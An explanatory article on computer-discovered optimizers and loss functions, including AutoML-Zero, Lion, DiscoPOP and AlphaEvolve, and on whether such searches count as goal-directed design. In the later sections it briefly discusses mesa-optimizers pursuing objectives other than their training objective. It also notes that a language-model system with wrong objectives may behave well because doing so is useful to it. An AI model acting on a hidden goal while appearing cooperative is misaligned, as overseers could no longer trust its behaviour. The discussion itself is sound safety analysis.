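# Machine-discovered optimizers and loss functions as cases of AI-designed training

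## How a machine can search for a training algorithm

People wrote most of the procedure by which neural networks learn. It consists of a formula that measures errors (the loss function), a rule that corrects them (the optimizer), and low-level code that runs both on a chip. Since about 2020, computer searches have produced working replacements for all three. Google researchers evolved an optimizer called Lion from an older one, GPT-4 wrote a loss function for training chatbots, and a system called AlphaEvolve rewrote code that helps train Google's Gemini models. Researchers call this kind of work AutoML, meta-learning or algorithm discovery.

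These cases raise two questions. The first is how far anything in the search designed the new component toward a goal, as an engineer would, and how much people or luck contributed. The second is what the component optimizes when someone trains a model with it. Both are hard to understand without knowing how ordinary training works.

### What one training run does

A neural network is a formula with a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training usually starts from random weights and repeats a short cycle. The computer runs the network on a batch of examples and computes the loss, a single number that grows as the outputs get worse. It then computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Finally, it updates every weight slightly, in a direction that should lower the loss. The optimizer is the rule that turns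 gradients into updates.

A network with one weight, $w$, that predicts $wx$ is enough to show the arithmetic. The only training example is $x=2$ with the correct answer 2, so the right weight is 1. The loss is $\frac{1}{2}(wx-2)^2$. If training starts at $w=3$, the prediction is 6, the loss is 8, and the gradient, $(wx-2)x$, is also 8.

Gradient descent, the simplest optimizer, subtracts a fixed fraction of the gradient:

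$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha g_t$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient at step $t$ and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. With $\alpha = 0.1$ the weight moves from 3 to 2.2, and the loss drops from 8 to 2.88.

Momentum replaces the latest gradient with a running sum in which older gradients gradually fade:

$$m_t = \beta m_{t-1} + g_t, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha m_t$$

The sum starts at zero, so the first step is the same as before. At $w=2.2$ the gradient is 4.8. With $\beta = 0.9$ the sum becomes $0.9 \times 8 + 4.8 = 12$, and the weight reaches exactly 1, where plain gradient descent would have reached only 1.72. On the next step the sum is still 10.8, which carries the weight past the target to −0.08. Momentum speeds up descent on a steady slope, but it can also overshoot.

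The rule that most of the searches started from, or tried to beat, is AdamW. Its core is Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, built from two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1) g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2) g_t^2$$

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t}$$

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \alpha\left(\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} + \lambda w_t\right)$$

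Both averages start at zero and are therefore too small at first, which the second line corrects. The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The last term, weight decay, shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In the example, with the usual $\beta_1=0.9$ and $\beta_2=0.999$, the averages after one step are 0.8 and 0.064, and the correction turns them into 8 and 64. The fraction is then $8/\sqrt{64} = 1$. With $\lambda = 0.01$ the decay term adds 0.03, and at $\alpha=0.1$ the weight moves from 3 to 2.897. If the gradient had been 800 instead of 8, gradient descent would have moved the weight by 80, while AdamW would have taken the same step of 0.103. Kingma and Ba counted it among Adam's main advantages that the learning rate roughly caps the size of a step, whatever the scale of the gradients.

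The W in AdamW comes from *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017). Common software at the time added a penalty for large weights to the loss. Adam then divided the penalty's gradient by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ along with the rest of the gradient, so the weights with the largest gradients decayed least. Loshchilov and Hutter moved the decay outside the division, and test error on their image-classification tasks fell by 15% relative to the old version. (Their formula does not multiply the decay by $\alpha$. The version above follows the PyTorch library, as does *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026).) AdamW has newer rivals, such as Muon, but *Spectral Allocation* (2026) still treats AdamW as the standard baseline for training language models.

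### Loss, optimizer and kernel

A search can change three parts of this machinery, with quite different consequences.

Training minimizes the loss, so changing the loss function can change the trained model even if the data and the optimizer stay the same. Suppose the one-weight network sees three examples, all with $x=1$, whose correct answers are 0, 0 and 3. Squared error is smallest at $w=1$, the mean of the answers, while absolute error is smallest at $w=0$, the median.

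The optimizer determines the path training takes toward a low loss. In the toy problem, all the rules above move toward $w=1$, but by different paths. In a large network, many settings of the weights give a low loss, so the path also affects where training ends up.

A search allowed to edit only the optimizer can still change what training minimizes. At $w=1$ in the toy problem, the gradient is zero, but AdamW's decay term keeps pulling the weight toward zero, so AdamW does not settle at the minimum of the written loss. Loshchilov and Hutter analyzed a simplified optimizer that divides the gradient of each weight $w_i$ by a fixed number $s_i$. In the notation used here, they proved that decay has exactly the same effect in this optimizer as adding $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i s_i w_i^2$ to the loss.

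A kernel is low-level code that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a chip. A better kernel does the same arithmetic faster, which saves time and money but, apart from rounding differences, doesn't change the trained model. Google Cloud reports that AlphaEvolve sped up one important Gemini kernel by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. If so, the kernel had taken up roughly a twentieth of the training time.

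### The inner loop and the outer loop

To search for a component, a computer has to try candidates, and the only general way to try one is to train something with it. That makes two nested loops. The inner loop is an ordinary training run that uses the candidate. The outer loop proposes candidates, compares the results of their inner loops and keeps some. Lu, Holt and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, write the aim of the outer loop as

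$$\max_{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\eta(\pi_K) \mid \text{train}(f_\gamma)\right]$$

The symbol $\gamma$ is whatever the search may vary, which can be a few numbers or the text of a program. The resulting loss function is $f_\gamma$, $\pi_K$ is the model after $K$ steps of training with that loss, and $\eta$ measures how well the model performs. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over training runs, because runs with different random starting weights score differently. The same formula applies to an optimizer or a complete learning algorithm, with the candidate in place of $f_\gamma$.

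The formula's inner loop minimizes $f_\gamma$ and its outer loop maximizes $\eta$. These two objectives have to be different. If a candidate loss were judged by its own value, a function that always returned zero would win. So $\eta$ is something the candidate does not define, such as accuracy on examples held back from training.

The evaluator is the program that runs a candidate and returns its fitness score, the number used to rank candidates. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) gives its evaluator in about twenty lines. The evaluator clears a small memory and gives the candidate training examples one at a time, letting it change the memory after seeing each correct answer. It then turns learning off, runs the candidate on new examples and returns the average loss.

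Training a full-sized language model thousands of times to rank update rules would take too much compute, so the inner loop runs on a small stand-in called a proxy task. AutoML-Zero compressed tiny images from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256, which let a single processor core evaluate thousands of candidates a second. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Lion, used proxy tasks that ran in under 20 minutes on one of Google's TPU chips. The target tasks could be more than 10,000 times larger.

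The algorithm that does best on the proxy task may fail on other tasks. Suppose the outer loop searches only for the best learning rate for gradient descent on the one-weight network, with the single example $x=2$ as its proxy task. It will settle on $\alpha=0.25$, which reaches the right weight in one step. On a task with $x=4$, each step multiplies the weight's error by $1-16\alpha$, which is −3 at $\alpha=0.25$, so training diverges. A learning rate of $\alpha=0.1$ would have worked on both tasks, but the search rejects it because it is slower on the proxy.

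Meta-overfitting occurs when improvement on the proxy task no longer carries over to larger tasks. Chen and colleagues detected it by scoring their evolving programs on a second task about 500 times larger than the proxy. At some point, the score on the larger task began to fall while the fitness score kept rising. This happened about 15% of the way through one run and about 90% of the way through another, and runs where it happened later tended to produce optimizers that generalized better. The usual defence is a series of increasingly large tests, where only candidates that beat the baseline on one test go on to the next.

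Even tests on progressively larger models stop short of the largest ones, though. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared 11 optimizers under equal tuning and found that even the best alternatives lost most of their lead over AdamW as models grew, down to a 1.1-fold speedup at 1.2 billion weights. Many of the larger speedups in earlier papers came from poorly tuned comparisons, so a reported gain over AdamW means little unless the reader knows how well AdamW was tuned.

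### Where the candidates come from

The part of the outer loop that generates the next candidate is the proposer. The main cases use three kinds.

**Random mutation with selection.** The standard form is regularized evolution, which Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, introduced for designing networks and which later searches took over for optimizers and whole algorithms. Picture a population of five programs, A to E, in order of age, with accuracies of 81, 64, 70, 74 and 59%. One cycle, in the order that AutoML-Zero uses, goes like this:

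1. Remove the oldest program. That is A, even though it has the best score.
2. Draw three of the remaining programs at random, say B, D and E.
3. Make the best of the three, D, the parent, and copy it.
4. Change the copy at random. In AutoML-Zero a mutation inserts or deletes one instruction, rewrites a whole block of instructions, or swaps one argument of one instruction.
5. Run the evaluator on the result, F, and add it to the population as the youngest member.

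The next cycle removes B, now the oldest program. Earlier methods removed the worst program in the sample instead. Real and colleagues found that removal by age makes the search explore more widely, while the older method narrows to programs that scored well early. Removal by age also limits the effect of luck. A program that scored 81% because of a lucky starting point is eventually removed, and its line continues only if its descendants also score well. Good programs need not be lost, because the 2018 algorithm records every model and returns the best one.

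Mutation makes random changes without regard to whether they are likely to help. Only selection steers the search toward better algorithms, and it needs a great many candidates to choose from. In the search space of AutoML-Zero, acceptable algorithms for even a trivial task can be as rare as one in $10^{12}$. Chen and colleagues scored more than two million random programs without selection, and the best was still clearly worse than AdamW.

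**Gradient steps on a learned rule.** If the component is a formula with adjustable numbers, the outer loop can apply gradient descent to those numbers. In the toy problem, let the adjustable number be the learning rate $\alpha$, and let the outer objective be the loss after one training step, which is $2(2-8\alpha)^2$. At $\alpha=0.1$ the slope is −38.4, so a larger learning rate would lower the loss. Subtracting 0.001 times the slope raises $\alpha$ to about 0.138 and reduces the loss after training from 2.88 to about 1.59. This is an informed proposal because the outer loop calculates which change should lower the loss before anyone scores the new candidate.

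Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, did the same with a small neural network as the update rule. It takes in a weight's gradient, stores some information about earlier gradients, and outputs the change to that weight. The outer loop added up the loss over the steps of a training run and propagated gradients back through 20 steps at a time. The learned rule beat Adam and other hand-designed rules on the kind of network it was trained on, even when that network had twice as many hidden units or a second layer. It stopped working when the network used a different activation function, the simple curve that each unit applies to its input.

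The method also biases the gradients if it differentiates through only a short stretch of training, and the finished rule is itself a network, which is hard for people to read. A variant, evolution strategies, avoids differentiating through training. It scores many randomly perturbed copies of the rule and shifts the rule's numbers toward those of the copies that did well, which estimates the gradient by sampling.

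Lu and colleagues first showed GPT-4 several established loss functions with their scores. GPT-4 replied with its reasoning, a name and code for a new loss function. Automatic tests then checked the code. If it failed, GPT-4 received the error message and tried again. If it passed, the inner loop trained a model with the new loss, and the resulting score was added to the conversation before the next request. After about 100 candidates, the search had found several that beat the established losses on the benchmark.

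*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes an evolutionary search that uses a language model in place of random mutation. A person supplies the first program and an evaluator that scores programs. The system draws a parent program and a few others from a database and gives them to the model with their scores. The model edits the parent, the evaluator scores the edited program, and the system adds it to the database.

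*How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several of these methods on components for reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. A search with a language model typically tests tens of candidates, while a search by mutation tests thousands; one run of the Lion search needed about 30,000. For a simple optimizer with a handful of inputs, the language model's proposals were clearly the best. For a reinforcement-learning loss, they did worst on the tasks used in the search but best on unfamiliar ones. Goldie and colleagues attribute this to how closely the proposals resembled the hand-written loss they started from. An informed proposal may therefore owe much of its quality to whoever wrote the starting point.

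The approach also failed when the model was given an optimizer with 20 inputs. The model could not make good use of them, and many of its programs crashed. The researchers did not try the approach on one rule, which had no similar hand-written rule to start from. They used o3-mini, a small model from early 2025, so 2026 models may not have the same trouble with many inputs, but the need for a starting point looks harder to remove.

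### The main cases in order

There were two forerunners before 2020. The first was the learned optimizer of Andrychowicz and colleagues. The second, *Neural Optimizer Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Bello, Zoph and colleagues, 2017), trained a controller network to write update equations from ready-made pieces. This search found PowerSign and AddSign, two rules that take larger steps when the gradient has the same sign as its running average.

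Mutation dominates the cases up to 2023 and language models the later ones. DiscoRL, which learned its rule by gradient steps, is the exception.

| Year | Case | What the search changed | Proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | AutoML-Zero | a whole learning algorithm, from empty programs | random mutation |
| 2020 | Baikal | a loss function for image classification | random mutation |
| 2021 | DQNReg | a loss function for reinforcement learning | random mutation |
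| 2023 | Lion | an optimizer, starting from AdamW | random mutation |
| 2024 | DiscoPOP | a loss function for learning human preferences | language model (GPT-4) |
| 2025 | AI CUDA Engineer, AlphaEvolve | kernels, among other code | language models |
| 2025 | DiscoRL | an update rule for reinforcement learning | gradient steps |
| 2026 | research agents | optimizers and reinforcement-learning losses | language models that also run experiments |

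## What would make such a search goal-directed design

Random mutation produced the optimizer Lion, and GPT-4 wrote the loss function DiscoPOP. Whether either process counts as design depends on what design requires, which psychologists and philosophers were debating in relation to evolution and human creativity long before anyone searched for optimizers.

### Blind variation and selective retention

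In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed that creative thought works by what he called blind variation and selective retention. People produce ideas without knowing which will work, test them, and keep those that do. According to Stein and Lipton (1989), Campbell used the same idea to explain why organisms fit their environments, why visual perception fits the world, and why scientific theories fit what they describe.

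A search can be blind without being random. A program that tries the learning rates 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in order uses no randomness, but its trials are blind because it would try each value whether or not that value was likely to work. Simonton (2022) admits in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* that he once equated blindness with randomness, although Campbell never did.

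Campbell gave examples of blindness but did not define it, and he later tried to replace the word with "unjustified". Simonton defines it with a number $v$ between 0 and 1 that measures how much the creator knows about an idea's usefulness before testing it. The closer $v$ is to 0, the blinder the idea, so a proposal can be partly blind and partly guided. When James Watson was working out how the four bases pair up inside DNA, he knew that one of four arrangements had to be right, so $v$ was about a quarter for each.

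Critics of the theory object that expertise guides creative people from the start. Simonton answers that creativity requires blindness, but he gets this result from his own formula:

$$c = (1-p)\,u\,(1-v)$$

Here $c$ is the creativity of an idea, $p$ the probability that it comes to mind at once, and $u$ its usefulness. An idea whose usefulness the creator already knows has $v=1$, so its creativity is zero. Because this is true by definition, it can't settle whether a well-informed search designs anything. But $v$ is still useful for comparing proposers. A random mutation has a $v$ near 0, while a language model trained on papers about optimizers presumably starts higher.

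*The Principle of Blind Variation*, which follows Campbell, holds that people can make informed trials only because they remember the results of earlier, blinder ones. If so, a language model that proposes a sensible loss function gets its head start from trials that researchers made and wrote up.

### Design without foresight

*Natural selection according to Darwin* recounts that Darwin often wrote as if natural selection were an intelligent agent that watched organisms and picked out improvements. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended this way of speaking and held that selection does produce design, but without a designer who foresees the result.

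In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, Dennett (1993) argues that selection only filters variants. It will keep a useful variant if one turns up, but the process that generates variants does not respond to what would be useful, so nothing guarantees that one will. Dennett doubts that human engineers differ from this by more than degree. Some engineers adopt, out of habit, whatever solution occurs to them, and others see the reasons for and against a design very clearly, but none tracks those reasons perfectly.

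von Bülow (2014), in *Natural Selection and Dennett's Stances*, replies that this gives selection too much credit. Talk of its "beliefs" does no work in the explanation, he argues, and selection shows design only in the minimal sense that it fulfils a function. Wasserman (2025), in *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection*, suspects that the word "selection" itself encourages people to imagine a mind at work.

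Unlike natural selection, a computer search favours what people have chosen. Researchers wrote the evaluator of AutoML-Zero, for example. They resemble breeders, who know what they want and leave the variation to chance.

### A causal test for agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world in a different way. Whether a system is an agent can then be tested by experiment instead of depending on how we choose to describe it. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

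Their main example is a mouse that starts on the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right wins the cheese with probability $0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.7$, and going left wins it with probability 0.3. If the experimenter changes this and puts the cheese on the right only 10% of the time, these probabilities swap, and a mouse that has had a chance to learn this will go left.

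The test also has a control, in which the experimenter cuts the link between the mouse's choice and where it ends up. A mouse that was choosing to get the cheese should then stop responding to the cheese's location. If it still responds, something else explains its behaviour.

Thermostats show why the chance to learn matters. If the heater started to cool the room instead of warming it, an installed thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold, so it fails the test. The thermostat together with its design process passes, because designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues similarly say that in reinforcement learning the training process is an agent, while the trained network, with its weights frozen, generally is not. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates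 them.

### The test on an evolutionary search

Suppose an evolutionary search looks for a learning rate for the one-weight network. Each cycle copies the best rate in a small sample, multiplies the copy by a random factor between ½ and 2, and scores it by the loss after one training step on the example $x=2$. The surviving rates will gather near the best rate, 0.25. If the example changes to $x=4$, the best rate becomes 0.0625, and the surviving rates will drift there.

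The control also gives the expected result. If the evaluator always returned the loss for one fixed learning rate, regardless of the candidate, changing the example would not affect which candidates survived. The loop as a whole therefore passes the test.

A single mutation does not depend on the task. If a parent has a learning rate of 0.1, its mutated copy gets a rate between 0.05 and 0.2, with the same probabilities whatever the task. Later mutations start from different parents on different tasks only because selection kept different parents.

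Other proposers can respond to a new task sooner. A gradient step on the learning rate uses the slope of the post-training loss with respect to that rate, which at a rate of 0.1 is −38.4 on the first task and +614.4 on the second. A small step therefore raises the rate on the first task and lowers it on the second, before anyone scores a new candidate. How soon a language model responds depends on its prompt. Kenton and colleagues point out that people can easily be told of a change in plain language, and a model can be told the same way through its prompt. If nobody mentions the new task, the model can only infer it from the scores.

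The loop and the proposer therefore need to be judged separately. Kenton and colleagues reach a similar result for a common reinforcement learning design, in which a "critic" estimates the reward of each action and an "actor" uses those estimates to choose actions. They find two agents when they model this system in detail, but only one when they model it more coarsely.

A loop also passes the test easily. Even Chen and colleagues' random programs, none of which matched AdamW, pass if someone keeps the best one, because a different score would have led to a different program being kept.

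### A matter of degree, or of description

One objection is that a yes-or-no test is too crude. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, make this complaint about Kenton and colleagues' test and offer a measure instead. It starts from Dennett's idea that people may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps to predict it. For a single choice between two options, the measure is

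$$\text{MEG} = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\beta(D \mid S)\right] - \log \tfrac{1}{2}$$

$D$ is the choice and $S$ is what the chooser observes. The model $\pi_\beta$ predicts the choice on the assumption that the chooser favours the better option, more strongly as $\beta$ grows. The second term is the accuracy of a coin-flip prediction. If a mouse that sees the cheese goes toward it 80% of the time, the best prediction has an average log-probability of −0.50 and the coin flip has −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

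The same calculation applies to a proposer. Suppose it must choose between two edits to a program, and which one helps depends on the task. Blind mutation picks the helpful edit half the time and scores 0. A language model that picked it 80% of the time would score 0.19.

A low score can also come from a lack of ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by asking how much of its ability a model uses:

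$$\text{GD} = \frac{R - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

$R$ is the model's average result, $R_{\text{random}}$ is what random actions achieve, and $R_{\text{full}}$ is what the model would achieve if it used its abilities fully. $R_{\text{full}}$ was estimated from subtasks. Eight language models had to build towers from blocks whose heights they could measure only imprecisely. Most scored below 1, often because they took too few measurements, and prompts meant to motivate them helped only somewhat. These models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about the proposers of 2026. The distinction between ability and effort still matters, because a proposer that finds nothing may lack the ability or may not be trying very hard.

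*Defining AI Agents (2026)* describes a test of "functional intentionality" that grades purpose by level. The lowest level covers systems that merely react and have no representation of a goal. Random mutation would belong at this level.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A score only measures how well a formal model fits a system, and several models may fit. For example, an observer might not be able to tell whether a player's goal is to win a tennis match or to win it by a certain margin.

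Searches for training algorithms have this problem. AutoML-Zero can be described as looking for algorithms that learn well, or as looking for algorithms that score well on tiny images. Both descriptions predict the same survivors as long as the algorithms that score well on tiny images also learn well. Once the search meta-overfits, only the second description still fits.

*The Veto Variable (2026)* replies to such doubts that a formal measure makes the interpretation explicit and relative to candidate objectives. This concedes a lot, because someone has to choose the variables and the candidate goal first, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the level of detail may affect whether their method finds an agent at all. Once those choices are fixed, though, the answer depends on an experiment and may surprise whoever made them. Choosing a candidate goal is also easier for a search than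 for a mouse, since the evaluator's code specifies one exactly.

When the proposer is a language model, its behaviour alone may still be a misleading guide to its goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents (2026)* warns that a capable system with the wrong objectives may behave well because good behaviour is useful to it. Random mutation does not raise this problem, because the whole proposer is a few lines of readable code.

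### Five questions for the cases

The loop and the proposer both matter, and both come in degrees, so five narrower questions are more useful than asking whether a search "designs".

1. Who set the target? Usually a person wrote the evaluator and chose the proxy task, which is already a large part of the design.
2. Are the proposals blind or informed? If they are informed, it also matters where the information came from.
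3. Does the proposer give reasons, and do they affect what it proposes? Mutation gives none. GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning before each loss function, but a model can write a plausible explanation that has no influence on its code. A direct check is to change or remove the reasoning and see whether the code changes.
4. Do the proposals change when the target or the feedback changes? This is the causal test, applied to the proposer alone. An informed proposer can fail it. If researchers restrict mutation to sensible building blocks, its proposals carry their knowledge but stay the same for every target.
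5. Who selected and edited the result? A search may return many good candidates. If people then pick one, delete half its terms and rewrite the rest, part of the design is theirs.

### When a search finds the base optimizer

What a component optimizes in use is separate from how it was produced. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish what a system is optimized for from what it optimizes. In their example, a person searched for a bottle cap shape that would keep water in the bottle, but the cap itself does not search for anything.

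Hubinger and colleagues use "optimizer" for any system that searches through possibilities for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents, not only for an update rule. A learning algorithm qualifies because it searches through settings of the weights. They call it the base optimizer, and its criterion, usually a loss or a reward, the base objective. Sometimes the network it produces also runs a search, for instance by comparing plans. Such a network is a mesa-optimizer, and its objective may differ from the base objective. They compare this to evolution, which selected human brains for spreading genes and produced people who may decide not to have children.

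In an evolutionary search for update rules, the update rule is part of the base optimizer. The evolutionary outer loop is what Hubinger and colleagues call a meta-optimizer, a system whose task is to produce a good base optimizer. They mention this arrangement only to exclude it from their analysis. A kernel found by evolutionary search is not itself an optimizer, although the search optimized it for speed.

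Programmers normally write the base objective, and only the mesa-objective, if there is one, emerges from a search. When an outer loop searches over loss functions, the base objective also emerges from a search, and people directly specify only an additional objective, the fitness score. A search over update rules can have a milder version of this effect if selection favours a mutation that adds a term like AdamW's weight decay.

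None of this means that the finished rule pursues the fitness score. Lion would stay the same if someone changed the score after the search had ended, although a training run with Lion would arrive at different weights if someone changed the loss.

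## AutoML-Zero, learning algorithms evolved from empty programs

In AutoML-Zero, Real and colleagues wanted the search to find the neural network, the gradient and the update rule together, starting from programs that contained no instructions. Most searches for training components start with a network and its gradients and look for a better way to use them.

### What a program contains

Each candidate is a short program with three functions. Setup runs once and can set starting values in the program's memory. Predict receives the features of one example, such as the numbers that describe an image, and writes its answer to a fixed place in the memory. Learn runs after Predict, receives both the features and the correct answer, and can change anything in the memory. In the main experiment, the memory held 8 single numbers, 14 vectors (lists of numbers) and 3 matrices (tables of numbers). Setup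 and Predict could each grow to 21 instructions, and Learn could grow to 45.

An instruction applies one operation to values in the memory and stores the result there. Real and colleagues chose the 65 operations by imagining a school curriculum that stops just before calculus. The list covers arithmetic, trigonometry, logarithms, products of vectors and matrices, maximum and minimum, averages and random numbers. It leaves out derivatives and machine-learning concepts, so a program that uses a gradient has to compute it from simpler operations.

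A mutation is twice as likely to delete an instruction as to insert one, which keeps programs short. A mutated constant is multiplied by a random factor between ½ and 2, and its sign flips one time in ten. Otherwise all options are equally likely, so an inserted instruction is as likely to be a cosine as a subtraction.

Each scoring task was to distinguish two of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images. Of the 45 possible pairs of classes, Real and colleagues used 36 for the search and kept 9 for choosing among the best programs from separate runs. For variety, half of the processes worked on handwritten digits instead. A program's fitness was its median accuracy over one to ten tasks. The main experiment ran on 10,000 processor cores for five days. By Real and colleagues' count, a single experiment evaluated a trillion programs.

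### How rare good programs are

Real and colleagues tested whether evolution was necessary, or whether generating programs at random and keeping the best would have been enough. Random search had no chance in the full space, so they made the problem much easier. The task was to predict a weighted sum of eight features. Programs could use only the operations that a known solution needs, and each function had exactly the same length as in that solution. A program was acceptable if its error was lower than that of a hand-written linear model trained by gradient descent.

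Even so, only about one random program in ten million was acceptable. Evolution succeeded about five times as often. When the sum also included a constant term, the rate for random programs fell to the one in $10^{12}$ mentioned earlier, and evolution's advantage grew to roughly 23,000 times. Both estimates come from the narrowed space, and good programs are presumably even rarer in the main experiment, where Predict and Learn could use 58 operations.

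Evolution needs far fewer tries than random search when it can build on partial solutions. For example, if a program needs two changes, each with a one-in-a-million chance, random search must make both at once, which takes about $10^{12}$ tries. If the first change alone improves the score, evolution can keep it while searching for the second, so about two million tries are enough. Evolution loses this advantage when a partial solution scores no better than none.

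### A two-layer network in a narrowed space

The next test used data labelled by a "teacher", a small two-layer network with random weights. Its first layer multiplies the features by a matrix and sets negative results to zero (ReLU). Its second takes a weighted sum of the first layer's outputs. Random search found no solution on this test.

With a single teacher to imitate, evolution found the teacher's formula and wrote the teacher's weights into the program as constants. The program did not learn, and learning would not have raised its score. With 100 tasks that each required different weights, fixed constants no longer worked, and evolution produced a program that learns them. It predicts $p = u \cdot \max(0, Mx)$ and then updates both layers:

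$$M \leftarrow M + e\,(u \odot H)\,x^{\top}, \qquad u \leftarrow u + e\,H$$

Here $e$ is the error times the learning rate, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. $H$ has a 1 for each first-layer unit with a positive output and a 0 for the others. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing gradients in layered networks, gives the same update of $M$ for squared error. The update of $u$ is only roughly right. The true gradient would change a weight three times as much if its unit's output were 3 instead of 1, but the evolved rule makes the same change in both cases.

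Evolution therefore found backpropagation, with one shortcut, but only in a heavily restricted search. According to the supplement, Real and colleagues started this search from random programs (the paper's introduction describes them as empty), fixed the length of every function, and allowed only the operations that such a network uses. The main experiment dropped all three restrictions, so it is better evidence of what blind variation can do.

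### From an empty program to the final algorithm

The first useful programs in the main run were linear models with fixed weights, as Real and colleagues recount. Gradient descent came next, in a flawed form that later mutations soon repaired. One intermediate program works like this:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot x), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \left(y - \frac{p}{1.3}\right)x$$

The correct answer $y$ is 1 for one class and 0 for the other. The function $\sigma$, which the evaluator supplies, maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. The textbook rule uses $y - p$, without the 1.3. If 40% of a group of nearly identical images belong to class 1, the textbook rule settles at $p = 0.4$ and assigns the group to class 0, which is correct for most of the images. The evolved rule settles at 0.52 and assigns the group to class 1.

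Further improvements followed, including better constants and, for a while, a ReLU. The final program has no ReLU, so the main run did not end in a two-layer network of the usual kind. It predicts with

$$a = x + n, \qquad b = x - n, \qquad p = \sigma(a^{\top} W b)$$

where $n$ is random noise. The matrix $W$ gives a weight to every product of two features, so the program can respond to combinations that a linear model misses.

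Real and colleagues removed one mechanism at a time, retuned the constants and measured how much accuracy fell. Removing the products of features lowered accuracy by 1.46%, while removing the noise lowered it by only 0.16%.

Removing the normalized gradients reduced performance by 1.20%. The paper describes them as gradients rescaled to length one, but the printed code divides only by the size of the inputs, so steps still shrink as the error shrinks.

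The most valuable mechanism, at 4.11%, was a form of weight averaging. The program keeps a running sum of all the weight matrices it has had during training. At the end of Predict it replaces the working weights with this sum, and Learn then puts the working weights back. During training the two functions alternate, so the swap has no effect. During testing the evaluator never calls Learn, so from the second test image on, the program predicts with the sum. Researchers had long known that averaged weights often predict better than the final weights. Mutation and selection produced this version's dependence on the evaluator without any model of how the evaluator works.

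In 13 of 20 runs, the winning program beat a hand-designed two-layer network on pairs of classes kept out of the search. The best program reached 84.06% accuracy on full-sized CIFAR-10 images, against 82.22% for the two-layer network and 77.65% for a linear model. It also outperformed them on three other image datasets. The comparison was fair in that the hand-designed models were tuned with as much computing power as was used to discover and tune the evolved program, but they were weak baselines. The search space could not express convolution, which the best image classifiers of the time relied on.

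People also had to edit the winning programs by hand. The raw code of the best one took the sine of the error before using it, a step the researchers deleted because it made no difference. More seriously, some programs used the length of a vector as their learning rate. This happened to work well on the small proxy tasks, but accuracy could drop sharply on larger images. The researchers found such lines by reading the code and replaced them with constants they could tune.

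### Changing the conditions

In a second set of experiments, Real and colleagues changed the tasks and looked at what evolved. To save computing time, they started from the two-layer network found earlier. They ran each condition 30 times, along with 30 control runs.

| Condition | Mechanism that evolved | Runs with it | Control runs with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 training examples, 100 passes | noise inside the network | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 (800 examples, 100 passes) |
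| 800 examples, 10 passes | a learning rate that shrinks during training | 30 of 30 | 3 of 30 (800 examples, 100 passes) |
| ten classes | a learning rate computed from the average weight | 24 of 30 | 0 of 30 (two classes) |

With only 80 examples, a network can memorize them without learning anything general. Adding random noise just before the ReLU makes memorization harder. This technique is related to dropout, a standard method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training.

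When training is short, large steps make quick progress at first and small ones let the weights settle at the end. One evolved program shrinks its steps with a single instruction that replaces the learning rate with its arctangent after every example. The arctangent of a small positive number is slightly smaller than the number, so the rate goes from 0.37 to 0.354 to 0.341, and reaches about 0.014 after 8,000 examples. People would normally write a decay schedule as an explicit function of time, but repeatedly applying the arctangent, which was on the list of available operations, also worked.

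In the third mechanism, the program averages all the weights, takes the absolute value, and uses the sine of the result as its learning rate. Real and colleagues report that this helps but say they cannot explain why.

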